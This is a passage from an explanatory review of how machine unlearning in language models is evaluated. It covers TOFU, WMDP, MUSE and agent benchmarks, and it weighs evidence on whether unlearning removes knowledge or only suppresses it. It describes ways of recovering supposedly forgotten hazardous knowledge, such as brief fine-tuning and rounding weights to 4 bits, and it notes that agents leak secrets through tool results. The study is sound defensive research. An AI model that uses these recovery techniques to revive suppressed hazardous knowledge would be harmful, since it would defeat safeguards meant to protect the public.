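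*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026) added a way to compare such scores with changes inside the model. It measures how strongly the model's prediction error responds to small changes in its weights, and how much unlearning alters that sensitivity. These measurements cover the target text, closely related text that the model should keep, and general text. The study tested 12 unlearning methods and four models on the WMDP, TOFU and MUSE benchmarks.

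On WMDP, NPO looked selective in Llama-3.1-8B's answers, with accuracy falling by 29% on hazardous questions and 16% on related ones. Sensitivity inside the model showed the opposite pattern, changing by 6% for hazardous text and 12% for related text. Across the 12 methods, selectivity in the answers was almost uncorrelated with selectivity inside the model (r = −0.13).

Models with similar scores can have changed in very different ways, but Ataee and Triantafillou state that their measure does not show whether knowledge is gone. A large change could mean that the knowledge was removed, that it was suppressed, or that the model now reaches the same fact in a new way. On TOFU, most runs hardly changed the sensitivity. Either the method failed, or facts learned in a short fine-tuning run need only a small correction.

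### Images and broader requests

Multimodal models are one of the survey's priorities for future work. Researchers have built new datasets for them but mostly still use unlearning methods designed for text. Such a method might stop a model from answering questions about a named person but leave it able to identify her from a photograph.

The survey's image benchmarks can reveal such gaps. CLEAR adds generated pictures to TOFU's 200 authors, with about 3,700 questions on images and 4,000 on text. MLLMU-Bench covers 500 invented people and 153 celebrities, with and without pictures. FIUBench pairs 400 synthetic faces with invented private details such as health records, and MMUBench tests common visual concepts.

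In March 2025, between the survey's two versions, Li, Geng and four colleagues proposed SAUCE, a method for removing chosen concepts from multimodal models. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features. Dorna and colleagues, and Ataee and Triantafillou, checked metrics on text-only models, so their findings may not carry over to images.

Another future direction in the survey is handling requests to forget a whole person, organisation or domain of knowledge, which researchers had already begun to study. Maini and colleagues describe the TOFU task as "entity level" forgetting because the model should forget everything about each invented author chosen for removal. A real person is harder to forget, partly because a model may be able to infer facts about them from information about other people.

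RWKU comes closer to a real request because it supplies only a name. However, Thaker and colleagues note that its creators' baseline methods could not both forget the person and preserve the neighbouring knowledge. This may sometimes be impossible, since a model that has forgotten everything about a singer can hardly keep everything about her band.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) discuss such requests in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to 25 August 2026. They point out that a request may not match any known part of the training data, since the fact may come from unknown documents or from a conversation that an AI system stored after its release. They therefore want each request to specify what to remove, what to keep and which parts of the system it covers, including search indexes, caches and stored memories.

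Under their standard, developers can claim that they have removed information only if it stays below a preset limit on every route they have identified, under every attack they try and at every later check. The system must also keep its other abilities. If any test is missing, the claim is unsupported.

### Unlearning in AI agents

In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a database search. They invented 5,000 people and put their personal details in one of four places: the model's weights, its prompt, a searchable collection of text or a structured database. They tested thirteen unlearning methods across three model families, applying each method only where it could work. They counted a secret as leaked if it appeared anywhere in the agent's record, including its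 reasoning, tool results and final answer.

When the secret was in the prompt or one of the two external stores, tests like those in TOFU and MUSE detected no leak, because they examine only the model's weights. The agents leaked the secret on 22–86% of queries. In one case, a filter kept a man's birth date out of the final answer, but the date appeared in the database result the agent received.

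An operator can easily fix some of these leaks by deleting a database record, and ordinary users may never see raw tool results. But a company might test only the model and then wrongly tell a customer that her data is gone.

A leak rate of zero can also be misleading, because an agent that has stopped working properly may leak nothing. In a control experiment that involved no unlearning, Yu and colleagues added a small set of weights trained only on other people's details. The agent stopped working properly on 92.8% of queries, and its leak rate fell to zero.

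The researchers also tested twenty published weight-editing methods on secrets stored in the weights, the only place where such methods should work. None demonstrably removed the secret. Most left it easy to extract, broke the agent or failed to match a retrained model. Only a method that corrupts the input achieved selective forgetting, and it leaves the weights unchanged. A model trained to refuse also resisted the test questions, but its refusals did not show that the secret had been removed from its weights.

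## Evidence from attempts to recover the knowledge

Researchers try to tell removal from suppression by getting the forgotten information back. Li and colleagues call this adversarial evaluation and divide the tests into three groups:

- Input-based tests change the question, for example by rephrasing it or translating it into another language.
- Logit-based tests examine the probabilities behind the model's answers, for example to guess whether a text was in the training data.
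- Model intervention changes the model itself, by training it further, rounding or pruning its weights, or editing its activations.

Logit-based tests check for traces of the forget set but do not recover knowledge. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten answers from many unlearned models by changing only the prompt. They have more options when they can change the model itself, and much of the dispute over whether unlearning removes knowledge concerns tests that do this.

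Li and colleagues treat successful recovery of the knowledge as a sign that it was suppressed rather than removed. That follows only if the test itself did not supply the knowledge. A failed recovery does not prove that the knowledge was removed, because another test might recover it.

### Testing facts that the retraining left out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the facts to be forgotten into two groups. They applied unlearning to both, retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. Testing the model on the retrained facts would not have shown whether unlearning had removed them, because the retraining would have taught them again.

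This works only if the groups are independent. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone work out that Pac-Man was released in 1980. If a model relearns the first date and can then also give the second, the second date was probably still in its weights.

They tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the MMLU exam and questions from WMDP. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they kept only 785 of 3,260. They tried unlearning with GradDiff, RMU and training on deliberately wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. After retraining, every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

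Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material.

The 88% figure includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 65% on questions with four options and the retrained model scores 57%, which is 88% of 65%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the retrained model has regained 32 of the 40 points that reflect knowledge, or 80%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which would count as 38% recovery.

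To check that the test can find hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model that certainly still had it. They taught invented people's birth years to the model's early layers, then let unlearning change only the later layers. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83%. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% on the same test, not far above guessing, so in this case retraining created little or no knowledge.

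The results were different when the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model the invented birth years before applying the three unlearning methods. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse. A method that succeeds on TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning, may therefore fail on knowledge from pretraining.

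The researchers tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and the result depended on its details. An early version accidentally gave some people with the same name different birth years, and the test did recover the information with that version. They found the error after a reviewer asked about duplicate names.

### Rounding the weights

Rounding a model's weights can bring back unlearned knowledge without any retraining. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, examined unlearning methods that also protect the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The survey's first version reports these figures, but the second cites the study without them.

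A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can erase small changes. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.50 and 0.60. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.51 to 0.53, the old and new weights both round to 0.50, and the change disappears. Unlearning methods that protect the model's other abilities tend to make small changes, which rounding can erase in this way.

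Rounding a model's weights uses no text about the forgotten subject, so it cannot teach the model the answers. Knowledge that returns after rounding is therefore some of the clearest evidence of suppression. Fan and colleagues saw this effect for NPO on the MUSE books but not on WMDP. When the knowledge does not return, unlearning may just have changed the weights more, and larger changes can also leave knowledge in place.

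### When a test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that some recovery tests put new information into the model. They trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and it then did significantly better on questions about others. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover.

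The questions must therefore share patterns that help a model choose the right option, even though each author was invented separately. If an unlearned model improved in the same way, a researcher could easily mistake this for the return of suppressed knowledge.

Feng and colleagues raise a similar concern about prompts, which could in principle contain the answers. A 100-token prompt, with about 32,000 possible tokens at each position, can carry 100 × log₂(32,000), or about 1,500 bits. An earlier study had used such a prompt to reach nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions from WMDP. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so they estimate that the correct answers would need 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or about 1,430 bits. The prompt would actually need even fewer, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right.

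But the estimate only gives how much information the prompt could hold. The earlier researchers had fitted the prompt to fewer than ten questions, so it could hardly have contained the answers to all the others. It could have conveyed a general trick, such as always choosing the longest option. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that this strategy scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

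The test format also matters. With that kind of prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it only had to choose a letter but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Further training also restored accuracy more reliably on letter choices than on the full text of the answers, particularly for NPO. Deeb and Roger measured recovery with multiple-choice questions, which showed that models could again pick the right answers but didn't test whether they could write them.

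### Comparison with models that never learned the material

The best way to tell whether a test recovers old knowledge or teaches it anew is to run the same test on a model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data and trained such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained one on the unfiltered data.

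They found that three other language models could all answer 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions from the answer options alone. The scores below separate these guessable questions from the remaining 868.

| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

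A model with little of this knowledge can therefore score about 40%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. In tests by Fan and colleagues, NPO and RMU reduced a different model's accuracy to 28% and 27%. Unlearning may have damaged that model's ability to guess sensibly, as well as its access to the facts. If further training then raised such a model's accuracy to 40%, the training might have restored only its ability to guess sensibly.

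Some recoveries are much larger. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU cut a model's accuracy on these questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on a handful of examples from outside the forget set raised it back to 62.4%. A handful of examples could not teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge had probably stayed in the model.

O'Brien and colleagues directly compared filtered models with models treated with circuit breaking, a method that suppresses knowledge by scrambling the activations for hazardous text, much as RMU does. They trained both further on the same encyclopedia text, which was unrelated to biological threats. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned in the models treated with circuit breaking. The filtered models' scores stayed the same, so the text could not have supplied the knowledge that came back.

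They also tested whether practice with multiple-choice questions alone would raise scores. After practicing on questions with the relevant biology filtered out, the model with the weaker filter and the unfiltered model each gained only about 2 points. But training filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats often raised their scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject and better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. This supports Feng and colleagues' objection, because scores rose without any correct facts to explain the gain.

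In *BLUR* (2025), training on harmless text always restored some unlearned knowledge, and restored more when the text overlapped more with the material used for unlearning. Such overlap makes results harder to interpret, because the training could have revived old knowledge, taught it again, or both.

A control can also reverse the conclusion drawn from a recovery test. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the forgotten images, after giving both the same further training. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced less of the forgotten material than the retrained control. On a dataset of faces, all the unlearned models produced more than the control. *UNO* tested image generators rather than language models, but its results show why a recovery rate means little without a control.

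Deeb and Roger's design answers part of the objection. They chose facts so that knowing some should not help a model guess the others, and their control confirmed this for the invented birth years. They had no such control for the historical dates, MMLU or WMDP, because Llama 3 had already learned that material in pretraining. Feng and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger's study but do not test its design.

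Retraining one of the filtered models on some WMDP questions and testing it on the others would show how much of the gain comes from shortcuts. Multiple-choice practice had only a small effect, which suggests that shortcuts are unlikely to explain a return to almost the original accuracy, though that practice was on other subjects. The study is therefore strong evidence that much of the pretrained knowledge survived unlearning, but the 88% is not an exact measure of how much.

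### What a guarantee would require

Li and colleagues suggest that the formal guarantee they call for might draw on information theory. Deeb and Roger offer a definition of that kind. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and imagine that the answer had been different. If unlearning truly removed the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the unlearned weights, U(θ), and the answer, Y, must be zero:

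I(U(θ), Y) = 0

This defines removal but does not provide a practical way to prove it, because researchers cannot directly calculate this quantity for a large model. Deeb and Roger instead use accuracy after retraining. They acknowledge that their test could miss facts if each were hidden in a separate part of the model.

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, which cites the survey, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) look for information that remains in a model's activations after unlearning. They train simple classifiers to tell from the activations, before and after unlearning, whether a question belongs to the forget set. They then estimate how much information about the answer the two versions of the model share. The answer is yes or no, so it contains at most 1 bit.

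On TOFU, a Llama model retained 0.41 bits of information about the data it was meant to forget after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a model trained only on the data to be retained. Models that retained more of this information also tended to be more vulnerable to recovery. For Llama, the correlation between the information retained and recovery by further training was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a standard membership inference attack.

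But a model can recognise that a question belongs to the forget set without knowing its answer. RMU performed best in this audit, whereas in the test with fine-tuned birth years it was the only one of three methods with a high recovery rate. A possible explanation from Deeb and Roger is that simple classifiers can miss information that is in the weights but does not appear in the activations. The estimate is also a lower bound, so a value near zero cannot certify removal, though a high value is a warning. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no certified guarantee.

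Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that the benchmarks TOFU, RWKU, WMDP and MUSE can detect suppression but cannot certify removal. They also find that none of the methods they review makes a model equivalent to one trained only on the retained data.

They identify differential privacy as the only family of methods in their review with a formal guarantee. It limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model:

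Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M(D) is the model that results from training on dataset D, D′ is a dataset that differs from D in one record, and S is any set of possible models. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with the record as without it. Developers achieve this by limiting each record's effect on a training step and adding random noise, which makes the model less capable.

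As with SISA, they must do this during training, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a model that was already trained without it. Differential privacy also protects single records better than widely repeated facts. If a fact appears in 100 records, ε grows from 0.1 to 10, and the limit rises from 1.1 to about 22,000.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ask whether removal is achievable. They distinguish methods intended to remove knowledge, such as gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, from methods intended to suppress it, such as RMU and training a model to refuse. No theory shows that the first group removes knowledge, and they argue that gradient ascent mostly suppresses it in practice.

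Part of Ren and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing a model's activations for three kinds of TOFU data: facts to forget, facts to keep and facts absent from its training data. After unlearning, the activations for the last two remained similar, while those for the facts to forget moved far away. If unlearning had removed those facts, the model should process them like facts it was never trained on. Instead, they seem to act as a signal that triggers responses imitating ignorance. Ren and colleagues suggest that removing the knowledge would require tracing the effects of the forget set through the weights and reversing them without harming other abilities.

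They also doubt that removal is always necessary. Data-protection law may require it, but suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They say that defending against the misuse of hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, while weakening the model's internal traces may be enough for memorised personal data.

Whether suppressing hazardous knowledge is enough is disputed, and the answer depends largely on who can change the model. A company that keeps its weights private can stop outsiders from retraining the model and can filter its answers, so suppression may be adequate. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain or round them, and the company cannot recall the copies.
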